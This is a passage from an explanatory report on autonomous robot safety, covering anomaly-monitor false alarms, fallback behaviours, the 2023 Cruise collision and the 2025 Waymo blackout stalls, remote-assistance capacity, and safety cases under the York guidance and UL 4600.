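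The same arithmetic applies to published results. In tests of Brusnicki and colleagues' small model, 97% of its alarms were correct, but half the test images were anomalous. If one image in 10,000 were anomalous, about 0.3% of its alarms would be correct.

Frequent false alarms limit what an alarm should trigger. A robot that checks its surroundings once a second and stops at every alarm would stop about every 99 seconds. This would make it impractical, and its stops would create new hazards for cyclists behind it. Human operators who received a hundred false calls for every real one would soon stop taking them seriously.

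An alarm that is correct less than 1% of the time can still be useful. In the example, it makes it 94 times as likely that the moment is unfamiliar. That may justify a mild response, such as slowing slightly and taking another look, while the robot keeps drastic responses for stronger evidence. The alarm also deserves more weight when unfamiliar conditions are more common. If one moment in 100 is unfamiliar, as it might be during a storm, about half of the same monitor's alarms are correct.

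Requiring a second monitor to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, 47% of the joint alarms are real, and the detection rate falls only from 95% to 90%. Independence is difficult to achieve because one patch of glare can cause errors in both monitors if they share a camera.

Runwal and colleagues suggest requiring several alarms in a row from the same monitor. If the verdicts were independent, requiring three alarms would cut the 16-bit version's false alarm rate from 47% to 10%, but it would also cut the detection rate from 77% to 46%. The false alarm rate would probably fall less than this, because a new verdict comes every two seconds and covers five seconds of video, so neighbouring verdicts share three seconds. Waiting for the third verdict would also delay the alarm by four seconds.

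### Novelties that researchers chose

All the detection rates above come from surprises that researchers selected or staged. Römer and colleagues changed the blocks, and Adejumo and colleagues wrote a list of 112 scenarios. A monitor is meant to catch conditions that nobody anticipated, and one that recognises these surprises may still miss the glass door.

There is good evidence that a model's accuracy depends on whether it has seen similar scenes in training. After further training, Adejumo and colleagues' model was right 94% of the time on new versions of scenes it had seen, but only 74% of the time when they held back whole groups of scenes. They had also chosen part of their written instructions by trying more than 30 versions on the same 235 clips, so they call for a new test with unseen scenarios.

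A test can also measure the wrong thing. Runwal and colleagues trained a conventional detector to separate photographs of damaged roads from photographs of undamaged ones, and it scored almost perfectly. But the two sets of photographs came from different collections, taken with different cameras in different places, and the researchers concluded that the detector had mostly learned to tell the collections apart.

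In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should aim to reject the robot's wrong predictions, whether or not the input is new, rather than detect novelty. By this standard, it should raise an alarm when a robot fails to see an ordinary child, but not when the robot safely steers round an unfamiliar model of pushchair. They found that the monitor that best detects novelty is not always the one that best detects errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same view and notes that learned components make mistakes even on their own training data.

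This seems right, and Römer and colleagues partly followed it by counting failed tasks instead of altered blocks. Counting failures changes what counts as success, but selection is still a problem because researchers have to find or stage the failures. Leahy and colleagues add that neither novelty detection nor ordinary runtime monitoring is designed to detect when the robot's model of itself or its surroundings has become wrong. A monitor may detect that the robot is braking badly without showing whether the cause is wet paving or worn brakes, which require different responses.

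A more convincing test would freeze the monitor's design in advance and run it silently on a working fleet. Reviewers could check the alarms fairly easily, but finding misses would be much harder. In the example above, the monitor misses five unfamiliar moments in a million, so reviewers would have to look through about 200,000 unflagged moments to find one. They could start with the moments before hard braking, collisions and calls for help, where misses that matter to the task are most likely.

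## What a robot should do once conditions are unfamiliar

An alarm about unfamiliar conditions prevents harm only if the robot then responds usefully. Even stopping, the obvious response, can cause harm if the robot is in a junction, on a tram line or in front of a fire exit. Marron and colleagues argue that developers can never list every situation a robot might meet, and they propose design principles for coping with the ones left out.

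One principle is to give the robot general rules, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Engineers separately define which sensor readings count as not understanding, and what slowing down means for each machine. A car on a motorway reduces its speed, while a delivery vehicle in a factory yard may stop at once. The same rule covers a dazzling door, a carnival float and anything else the robot cannot interpret. Defining what counts as not understanding is the hard part, because a robot can misread a scene without registering any uncertainty.

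Marron and colleagues based the principles on discussions with scientists and engineers, and extended them after a workshop for students. These proposals are sensible but did not come from tests.

### What each response requires

Slowing down is the mildest response, so it suits a monitor that raises many false alarms. If the campus robot slows from 2 metres per second to 1, its stopping distance on wet paving in glare falls from 3.4 metres to 1.3. But the monitor has to raise the alarm before the child steps out. On a fast road, a slow vehicle may also be hit from behind.

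To stop, a robot needs a place where it can stand without doing harm and enough energy to remain there. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo robotaxis idled in holiday gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 until their batteries ran out, and then blocked traffic for hours.

A robot that has left its operational design domain (ODD) can try to return to it. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, an underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep rises. A car caught in extreme weather can't change the weather, but it might move to a safer place. To do that, it needs a clear path, a correct map and good evidence that nobody is in the way. In Atlanta, for example, a Waymo car that pulled over for safety drove into a flooded car park.

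Probing means acting to find out more. Marron and colleagues imagine a factory vehicle whose narrow route is blocked by a large unknown object. The vehicle could compare a camera image with pictures online, then prod the object gently to see whether it is an empty cardboard box. Probing may require an arm or an extra sensor that the vehicle doesn't need for its usual work. The vehicle also needs some confidence that prodding is harmless, so it can't prod an object that might be a person under a blanket.

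Warnings help people who can notice them and get out of the way. A robot can also announce what it is about to do, which might have helped the airport passengers who couldn't tell whether a cleaning robot was letting them pass. If a robot is stuck with no connection, even a printed sticker with its identity lets a passer-by report which robot it is.

After any of these responses, the robot should check whether the response worked. Marron and colleagues contrast this with a fly that keeps hitting the same window. They also describe a robot that fell while climbing out of a vehicle that appeared to be still moving, in a 2015 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The robot might have stayed upright if it had noticed that it was moving forward or beginning to shake.

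### When stopping makes things worse

Engineers often treat stopping as the safe default because a stationary robot can't run into anybody. Thieme and colleagues question this default, citing more than half a dozen robotaxis that stopped in a San Francisco street in June 2022 and blocked it for a couple of hours. In the following hypothetical cases, stopping at once may be worse than another option.

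| Situation | If the robot stops at once | What may be safer | What that requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car entering a flooded lane | The water may rise around it, or a car behind may hit it | Reverse or turn round before the water gets deep | Early detection and a clear road behind |
| Car in a junction with dead traffic lights | It blocks other traffic, including fire engines | Finish crossing, then park | A rule for dead lights and a view of the crossing traffic |
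| Drone over water | It hovers until its battery runs out | Fly to the nearest shore | Enough charge and working navigation |
| Delivery robot in front of a fire exit | People may be unable to get out | Creep along the wall until the exit is clear | Knowing that the door is an exit, and that nobody is in the way |

The right choice can also change while the robot waits. A delivery robot that pauses in front of a fire exit does no harm until the alarm goes off. A drone may be right to hover for ten seconds while its navigation recovers, but after ten minutes it may not have enough charge to reach land. A plan that ends with "stop" therefore leaves out how long the robot should wait and what it should do next.

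### Crossing the edge of the ODD

Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to plan for when a robot leaves its ODD, using a model with four states that depend on whether the robot is inside its ODD and whether it is operating autonomously.

| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Operating autonomously | Normal operation | Higher risk, so the robot should leave this state |
| Not operating autonomously | For example, a person drives on an ordinary day | For example, a person drives through snow |

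There are 12 possible moves between these states, and developers have to work out how each could be unsafe. Two of these moves should never happen, because the robot would be switching on its autonomy outside the ODD. When a robot in normal operation gives up control, the move is safe only if somebody takes over successfully and in time. An autonomous ship that needs a wide channel, for example, may have to hand control to its crew and take it back repeatedly as the channel narrows and widens. It could avoid some of these handovers by choosing a wider route.

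The guidance's claim that a robot outside its ODD "should be safe" once it stops operating autonomously is too broad. It holds if a person has taken control or the robot is standing somewhere harmless, but a drone that switches off its autonomy over a lake with nobody at the controls will probably fall into the water.

Developers then define a minimum risk strategy, the planned behaviour or set of behaviours that keeps risk lowest once the robot can no longer operate normally. A satellite in "safe mode", for example, turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the ground and listens for commands. Developers must justify the strategy and show that the robot carries it out. Hawkins and colleagues also want developers to record which risks each group is prepared to bear, because the engineers who judge a car's risk acceptable are usually not the people exposed to it.

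Carmakers use a similar term, "minimal risk condition", for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that this stop need not be the option with the least risk.

The four-state model helps with snow but not with surprises inside the ODD, such as the campus collision. The two best-documented failures of fallback behaviour, both in San Francisco, also began in normal operation, as far as the public accounts show.

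### The Cruise car that moved again

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing Market Street with a Nissan beside it. A pedestrian crossing against the signal passed through the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The times below come from investigation reports that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator and from Koopman's reconstruction based on them.

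| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h, then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
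| 5.8 | The software registers a fault in the car's movement and begins a stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

The engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the technical cause, found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed. The software detected a collision but misidentified where on the car it occurred. It located impacts using the tracked positions of objects just beforehand. At that moment the pedestrian was so close that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, and the software recorded a side impact.

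That conclusion mattered because Cruise had set different responses for different collisions. A frontal collision with a person would have led to an emergency stop. After a side collision, the car was to pull over into the outermost lane, away from traffic. It was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed where it was if either the impact or the lane edge had been identified correctly.

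The car's eventual stop was partly luck. Cruise ranked five "degraded states" by how well the car could still drive, from a minor fault that could wait until the end of the day to a total loss of autonomous driving, when the car would stop in its lane. The ranking didn't consider how much information the software had about the people nearby. The car stopped because the pedestrian's body made its wheels turn at different rates, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres, although her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

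Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided the collision. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have. Koopman, citing calculations in Exponent's report, says that braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane would have prevented contact. He also criticises the software for tracking her and the Nissan without considering that they might hit each other. They disagree much less about the car's movement after the collision. Exponent says that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

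Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it blocks the road. In this case, remote staff would have connected if the car had stood still for about three more seconds. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet. They would have needed a little longer to understand the scene, but waiting would only have blocked a lane late on a Monday evening.

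He suspects that Cruise designed its cars to clear the road quickly because the public was angry about earlier robotaxis that had stopped and blocked traffic. If so, Cruise's attempt to fix that fallback behavior helped create a worse one.

The remote staff could have warned somebody too. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. When rescuers arrived, they used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still.

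### The power cut

Waymo's cars failed in the opposite way on 20 December 2025, when many of them waited too long. A fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers stop and then take turns, but a car may also ask a remote helper to confirm that it can go.

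According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the outage led to a spike in requests for confirmation, and helpers fell behind. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo said that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that a car that requests help waits until a helper has dealt with the request. The cars therefore waited, some in the middle of junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

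CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in junctions, compared with 7,000 successful crossings. That is less than one stop per hundred crossings, although some stops may have gone unreported. The success rate alone may understate the disruption, because each stopped car could hold up a whole street, and the power cut had already filled the streets with traffic.

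At 4 pm, Waymo told a newspaper that it was still operating. At 5:46 pm, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo paused the service at 6 pm and told its cars to pull over or return to base. The chief executive wrote at 8:24 pm that all the reported locations were clear.

San Francisco's filing mentions three events in which robotaxis directly affected the fire department's response. The city also describes long waits for its emergency dispatchers. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), the surge had also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders, so people trying to report a blocked road had to wait.

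The accounts differ on the cause. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G mobile network failed, while Waymo blamed the backlog. Both may have contributed, since *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) also reported that the outage had knocked out mobile networks. The cause affects the remedy, because adding helpers doesn't help a car that can't reach them. Waymo cited trade secrets when it declined to tell a public meeting how many cars had stalled or when, according to *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026).

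Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and said they had worked during smaller outages. After the larger outage, it began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Marron and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2020 that robots collect news of storms and other hazards while they work. Such information should help in the next power cut, but not necessarily in an earthquake, when the lights may be out, the mobile network down and the road ahead covered in bricks.

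### Why help runs out

Remote assistance needs few staff because robots don't usually need help at the same time. Suppose each robot in a fleet of 1,000 needs one minute of help every ten hours. The fleet makes 100 requests an hour, which keeps fewer than two helpers busy on average, so 50 helpers would seem to be far more than enough.

Then the power fails and all 1,000 robots ask for help at once. If each request still takes a minute, 50 helpers need 20 minutes to answer them all, and the average wait for an answer is about ten and a half minutes. To do this within two minutes, the company would need 500 helpers, nearly all of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

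The queue can also grow for as long as the emergency lasts. If 60 requests arrive each minute and 50 helpers each answer one a minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After an hour, 600 robots are waiting, and the next one waits about 12 minutes. Unusual scenes probably also take longer to judge. If each request takes 90 seconds, the 50 helpers can answer only about 33 a minute.

Waymo told the hearing that it has about 70 helpers on duty at any time for its whole fleet. If its cars' 7,000 crossings of dark junctions had been spread evenly from noon to 6 pm, there would have been about 19 a minute. Even if every crossing had required a minute of help, 70 people could have kept up. The backlog therefore suggests that requests came in bursts, took much longer than a minute, or failed to get through. Average demand is a poor guide to whether a company has enough helpers for an emergency.

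Helpers could work faster, but they would make more mistakes. Suppose halving the time per request raises their error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The longest wait falls from 20 minutes to ten, but the 1,000 requests now produce about ten wrong answers instead of one, and some of those might send a car into the path of a fire engine.

A better approach is to reduce the number of questions. If 40 cars are waiting for advice about the same dark junction, one helper could answer for all of them, as long as each car still checks for traffic. A company could also deal first with cars blocking an emergency route. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if helpers treat each car as a separate problem.

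Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman said in the same article that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. In July 2026, a federal lawmaker proposed standards intended to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026). A backup centre in another city would help if the first one lost power, but cars in a city without a mobile network would still need some way to get out of the road by themselves.

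### Handing over control

Waymo's helpers mostly answer questions while the car keeps driving. In other systems, a person takes the controls. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took about 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an autonomous car. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

A driver may grab the wheel or brake well before the 35 seconds are up. But steering well requires knowing where the other vehicles are, how the road bends and how the car responds, and a driver who has been reading a message has to work all that out while the car is moving. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a driver can make an emergency stop, but it does show why it is dangerous for a car to give up control on a motorway bend.

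A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, caused the first recorded pedestrian death involving an autonomous test car. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to predict her path or slow down. It relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene, but that person was looking at her phone, according to Thieme and colleagues. An attentive driver might have braked in time, but watching a machine that nearly always works is dull, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that people are generally bad at it.

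Operators can get worse at rescuing a robot as it becomes more reliable, because they get less practice. If a robot needs rescuing only once a year, its operator may have forgotten how to do it, and will probably have to do it in bad weather or heavy traffic. Operators can also intervene when they shouldn't. A person who doesn't understand why a car has slowed may override it and accelerate towards something only the car has detected.

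Distance adds further problems, because someone controlling a ship from shore can't feel it roll or hear an engine change pitch. It must also be clear at each moment whether the person or the machine is in control, or neither may steer.

Handing over control can therefore be part of a fallback, but it is a poor last resort. A car that needs a driver to take over in 35 seconds has to handle the situation itself until then, and it also needs a plan in case nobody responds.

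### Fixed fallbacks or reasoning about the scene

A developer can give a robot a few fixed fallbacks and test them thoroughly, or let software work out what each scene requires. Fixed fallbacks are easier to check. Stopping in lane, for example, depends mainly on speed, grip, gradient and the distance to the vehicle behind. With five values for each, there are 625 combinations to test, compared with 244 million for the campus team's 12 conditions. With fixed fallbacks, people nearby can also learn what the robot will do.

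The best evidence for fixed rules in these cases is that Waymo's cars crossed 7,000 dark junctions by treating dead traffic lights as a four-way stop. But a fixed rule can fail if the robot misjudges when to apply it. Cruise's car followed its rule for side collisions after a frontal one. According to Bloomberg, Amazon's drones in Oregon had a sensible rule to switch off their motors after landing, but applied it while still in the air. Testing the manoeuvres themselves more thoroughly would not have prevented either accident.

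The case for reasoning is that unfamiliar scenes differ in ways that a short list of rules can't capture. The delivery robot should stay put in front of a blank wall but move away from a fire exit, even though the two produce similar lidar readings. Marron and colleagues point to motorists in Japan who turned round and fled from the 2011 tsunami. Some had probably not seen the wave and were copying the drivers in front. Copying worked because those drivers had better information. Robotaxis that copied other robotaxis with the same software might only have made San Francisco's queues longer.

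People's success in such situations doesn't show that a machine can do the same. Adejumo and colleagues' model does something close to this by predicting what a driver should do next, but it was less accurate on new kinds of scene and far too slow to use on the road. Faster and more accurate models will probably follow, but the test used recordings, so the model's choices could not affect the scene.

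Accuracy alone wouldn't settle whether a fixed rule or a reasoning system is better, because some mistakes do much more damage than others. Suppose a rule of always stopping is right in 80% of unfamiliar scenes, and each mistake blocks a road, which counts as 1 unit of harm. A reasoning system is right in 90%, but half its mistakes injure somebody, which counts as 100 units. The average harm per scene is 0.2 units for the fixed rule and about 5 for the reasoning system.

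In unfamiliar conditions, the reasoning software should probably only choose among a small set of manoeuvres that engineers have verified. If it doesn't choose in time, the robot uses a default that suits the place, such as clearing a junction before stopping. The software could do much of the slow reasoning in advance by marking acceptable stopping places along the next few streets. A separate check would then have to approve any movement.

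Koopman's condition is that a robot must know where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. This check matters more than having a set of prepared manoeuvres, which Cruise's software also had. Cruise's car would have failed the check, because it had been tracking a pedestrian a few seconds earlier and could no longer account for her, so it would have stayed still and called for help. In a citywide emergency, a thousand other cars might also be waiting for help, so an operator would need to put any car that has just hit something at the front of the queue.

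## Building a safety case that allows for the unforeseen

Before the campus robot makes its first delivery, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough to run among students and children. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision, so that a reviewer can check them beforehand and an investigator can find out which one was wrong after an incident. Unanticipated interactions make a safety case hard to write, because the team has to address hazards it hasn't thought of.

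### Inside and outside the operating context

Hawkins and colleagues provide argument patterns, which are templates with gaps for a particular robot's name, hazards and evidence. The top claim is that the robot is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They support this claim with two others, that the robot is sufficiently safe inside its operating context and that it remains so outside that context. The operating context consists of the operational design domain (ODD), the tasks the robot does on its own, and the scenarios its developers expect it to meet.

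In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) consider it unrealistic to assume that a robot will always stay inside its operating context. Snow, for example, can start falling halfway through a delivery. This is a reason to keep the claim about operation outside the context, even though the robot isn't supposed to be there.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. The weaknesses in the last column are hypothetical.

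| Claim | Main evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The developers have described the operating context properly | Expert review, simulation, records from working robots | No reviewer knows about the new glass door |
| They have identified the hazardous scenarios | Analysis of the robot's decisions, independent review | The reviewer overlooks the same things as the analysts |
| The safety requirements deal with those scenarios | A written justification for each scenario | The justification assumes dry paving |
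| The robot meets the requirements | Tests, simulation, mathematical proof | The testers used new brakes |
| The robot stays safe outside the context | Tests at the edge of the ODD and of the minimum risk strategy | The tests cover only a few points along the edge |

Hawkins and colleagues also mark where the evidence needs a separate argument, called a confidence argument. The main argument for the campus robot might rely on a measured stopping distance. The confidence argument would justify trusting that measurement, for example by giving the number of test runs and the wear on the brakes.

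Confidence in the hazard list matters most because every later step depends on that list. If it omits glass doors, nobody writes a requirement about reflections or tests for them, yet the finished safety case looks complete.

Mathematical proofs can also miss unforeseen interactions. Engineers can prove that a model of the robot always stops in time, even in situations nobody tested. But if the model omits reflections, they have proved the robot safe only on a campus without them. Hawkins and colleagues therefore recommend using such proofs with caution and combining them with tests.

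The approach also leaves unclear how much evidence is enough, as McDermid and colleagues acknowledge. One team could support the braking claim with ten test runs and another with ten thousand, and both would have followed the pattern.

### A short case for the delivery robot

The team first has to decide what "sufficiently safe" means, which Hawkins and colleagues leave to other guidance. Suppose the university will accept at most one injury per 100,000 deliveries. By the rule of three, the team would need 300,000 deliveries without an injury to show this directly. Twenty robots, each making 15 deliveries a day, would take 1,000 days, so before launch the team has to build its argument from smaller claims that it can test.

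If the robot now keeps to 1.5 metres per second on wet paving in low sun, its stopping distance in glare is 2.25 metres. Part of its safety case might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence before launch | Assumption | Sign that the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stops within 2.25 m on wet paving in glare | Tests with a child-sized dummy | Deceleration is at least 1.25 m/s² and the delay at most 0.9 s | A recorded stop with weaker braking or a longer delay |
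| It keeps to the lower speed when necessary | Evening drives after rain | Its sensors recognise paving that is still wet after the rain has stopped | It travels faster while ground staff report wet paving |
| People rarely step out less than 3 m ahead | A week of filming | Their habits don't change after launch | Close encounters become more common |
| Its map shows every glass door | A survey of the buildings | The buildings office reports changes before work starts | Somebody finds a door that the office didn't report |
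| In snow, it waits without blocking anyone | Trials at each stopping place | Staff collect it within 30 minutes | A robot waits longer than that |

The team should set the alarms for braking and delay at the values it assumed, even though the robot can tolerate a somewhat worse value of either one alone. With a delay of 0.9 seconds, it would still stop within three metres if its deceleration fell to 0.7 m/s². With its normal wet braking, it would still stop in time after a delay of 1.3 seconds. But a delay of 1.2 seconds combined with a deceleration of 0.9 m/s² would require 3.05 metres, and the robot would reach the child. Alarms set at 1.3 seconds and 0.7 m/s² would miss this combination.

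The robot's log records when it detected a child but not when the child came into view, so engineers have to work out the earlier time from recordings to measure the delay. They also need to count the stops made on wet ground, because a month without a weak stop isn't evidence that the robot brakes well in the wet if it didn't rain.

### A claim that nobody can prove

The main claim in the York pattern for hazard identification is that the developers have identified all hazardous scenarios. But elsewhere in the guidance, Hawkins and colleagues say that nobody can exhaustively specify the scenarios in an open environment such as a city street. Their explanation of the claim is also weaker, requiring only that developers have identified the scenarios "sufficiently".

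They probably mean the weaker version, but the wording still matters because a single unlisted door disproves a claim about all scenarios. A developer who signs such a claim knows it is almost certainly false, and a reviewer who gets used to excusing it may excuse other false claims too.

The York guidance takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard, which refers to safety in "a given operating environment". Koopman (2025) asks whether this definition is broken, because autonomous systems work in surroundings that change and that nobody has fully defined. Rueß and Burton similarly warn that gaps in the specification leave people unsure whether the statements in a safety case reflect how safe the system really is.

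A safety case can set a limit on the remaining risk instead of claiming to cover all hazards. Suppose the robots make 30,000 trial deliveries, and nobody finds a hazardous scenario that was missing from the analysis. By the rule of three, the chance of meeting one is below 1 in 10,000 deliveries. Outside testers then stage 60 surprises that the developers don't know about, and the robot never harms the test dummy. By the same rule, the chance that a similar surprise leads to an injury is below 1 in 20.

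Multiplying the two limits gives a limit of one injury from an unlisted scenario per 200,000 deliveries. That is half the rate the university will accept, which leaves the other half for known hazards. The trial takes 100 days, a tenth of the time needed to show the injury rate directly. The combined limit holds with at least 90% confidence, because each of the two limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

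The 60 surprises are the weak point, because real ones may be harder to handle than those testers know how to stage. If the trial turns up new scenarios, the team would also need a different calculation, such as Good–Turing estimation. Finally, a hazard counts only if somebody recognises it, which is unlikely if nobody is in the robot's way at the time.

Another way to repair the argument is to list the reasons to doubt it, which safety engineers call defeaters. For the claim about stopping within 2.25 metres, a defeater might cast doubt on the conclusion itself (a robot once slid further on wet moss), the evidence (the brakes in the tests were new), or the inference from the evidence to the conclusion (the testers used one kind of stone, but the campus has three). The team then answers each defeater with more evidence or a design change, or records it as unresolved.

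Listing defeaters helps because it is usually easier to say why you might be wrong than to prove you have thought of everything. But the list doesn't show how much doubt remains. A case with two open defeaters may be weaker than one with ten, and a team that writes down few doubts may not have looked for them. Rueß and Burton suggest making a system "as certain/confident as reasonably possible", by analogy with the rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. That seems a sensible aim, but somebody still has to judge when further checking is no longer worth the effort.

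The robot also needs requirements that apply when the list is incomplete. For resilience, Hawkins and colleagues refer readers to their stage on hazardous failures, but that stage concerns failures that analysts can identify from the design. Their discussion of robustness, in an earlier stage, is more useful. They expect analysts to identify a type of failure, such as odd lighting that makes the robot register an object that isn't there, even if nobody can predict the particular event, and the design then has to cope with every failure of that type.

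Using one of the sentence templates in the guidance, the campus team could write two such requirements:

- If the robot cannot confirm that it would detect a person within 0.9 seconds, then the robot shall travel at no more than 1 metre per second.
- If the robot loses track of a person who was within 3 metres, then the robot shall stay still until it or a remote helper has accounted for them.

At 1 metre per second on wet paving, the robot can react up to 2.6 seconds late, for any reason, and still stop before reaching a child three metres ahead. The requirement fails if the robot wrongly confirms that its camera is working well. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim, with evidence, that this confirmation is reliable.

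### How the standards treat unknown hazards

Under ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without a fault, developers set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, then choose a validation target that would show they have met it, such as a distance to drive without hazardous behaviour. They don't have to find every unknown hazard, but after release they have to watch for new ones and respond to them. The university's limit of one injury per 100,000 deliveries works like an acceptance criterion, and 300,000 deliveries without an injury would be a matching validation target.

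UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires developers to argue in a safety case that their product is acceptably safe, rather than to reach a minimum score on a driving test. The argument has to cover maintenance, incidents and departures from the operational design domain (ODD) as well as normal operation.

UL 4600 deals with unknown hazards largely through safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Some indicators show whether the robot behaves safely, and others show whether the assumptions in the case are true or whether service data look as expected. The last column of the campus table contains indicators of the second kind. They are especially useful when injuries are rare, because poor braking on wet paving can reveal a false assumption long before anyone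 gets hurt.

One bad event doesn't necessarily disprove a claim about a rate. The blog that published *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* advises checking the fleet's history to see whether an incident is the rare one the case allowed for or part of a trend. If the campus robots really injure one person per 100,000 deliveries, there is an 18% chance of at least one injury in the first 20,000, but only about a 2% chance of two or more. The team should still investigate the first injury at once, because its cause may reveal a false assumption even if the rate is as expected.

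The first edition of UL 4600 requires an independent assessor but allows that person to work for the company, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Koopman encourages companies to use an outside body. Meeting the standard earns no special certificate, and a company might not announce that it has done so. The public may therefore never find out whether anyone independent has looked for missing hazards.

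People also disagree about what the safety case should show. In the car industry, safety usually means the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, thinks this definition is too weak and compares it to choosing food because it isn't poisonous. In his view, the usual test shows only that a car isn't dangerous enough to recall.

Koopman and Widen (2024) add that a robotaxi that stops in front of an emergency crew can lower its own crash risk while raising the risk to somebody else. In other work, they argue that, besides reducing overall harm, self-driving cars should avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, avoid negligent driving and follow industry safety standards. For the campus robot, this means counting blocked ramps and fire exits as well as collisions. A robot that met the university's injury limit by stopping in front of wheelchair users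 would not be acceptable, and the injury rate alone wouldn't show the problem.

### Keeping the case true after launch

The top claim in the York pattern covers the robot's entire operational life, but the guidance covers only work done before the robot enters service. Hawkins and colleagues leave operational safety management, which includes monitoring the robot and responding to incidents, to other processes. McDermid and colleagues say that keeping a robot safe throughout its life is among the issues that still need work. A team that only follows the guidance will therefore have little support for its top claim once the robot's software is updated or a new door is installed where it works.

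A dynamic safety case is one way to fill that gap. Engineers link each claim to data from the working robot and decide in advance how they will adjust the robot and the argument when the data change. If someone reported a new glass door on the campus, the team would stop relying on the claim about glare. They would slow the robots to 1 metre per second near the building until the robots had been tested there, then restore or revise the claim.

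Parts of a safety case can be updated automatically within seconds. A static safety case contains a fixed judgement of how well a robot's object detector works. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance would replace that judgement with the running estimate they compute for their self-parking car. The estimate accounts for light and weather, as well as doubts about the training data, the learned model and the testing. In thick fog, the car could then slow down because the evidence in its safety case applies less well.

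The estimate covers only conditions the engineers included. The software accounts for the sun's angle but not for a door that reflects the sun, so it could report high confidence on the afternoon of the campus collision. Slower reviews by people are therefore still necessary, because a person can add a condition that nobody had thought of before.

Software updates are a good test of whether the links in a dynamic case are complete. For example, a link between the claim about school buses and the prediction software would have required new tests before Waymo's faulty release in August 2025. But someone would have had to record the link, and perhaps nobody realised that the claim depended on the software.

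A busy team will also be tempted to relax a threshold if the indicator keeps raising alarms and no one gets hurt. Requiring someone outside the team to approve the change would help, as would recording the old threshold and the reason for changing it.

### What regulators asked for

Regulators in several industries have said what they would want to see in such a case. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a September 2024 workshop in Manchester, where researchers, engineers and six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed four inspection robots. The six bodies covered workplaces, nuclear sites, railways, shipping, the environment and aviation.

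| Robot | Job | What the case should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | Looks for landslips and overgrown plants beside the track | Straying into working areas, trespassers, theft |
| Nuclear | Photographs a room containing radioactive material | Mapping errors that cause missed inspections, and failures with nobody there to help |
| Underwater | Photographs and pinches the poles of a pier | Differences between inshore and offshore conditions, and performance that declines over repeated tasks |
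| Drone | Finds fires and sprays them | Decisions in uncertain surroundings, encounters with people, hacking |

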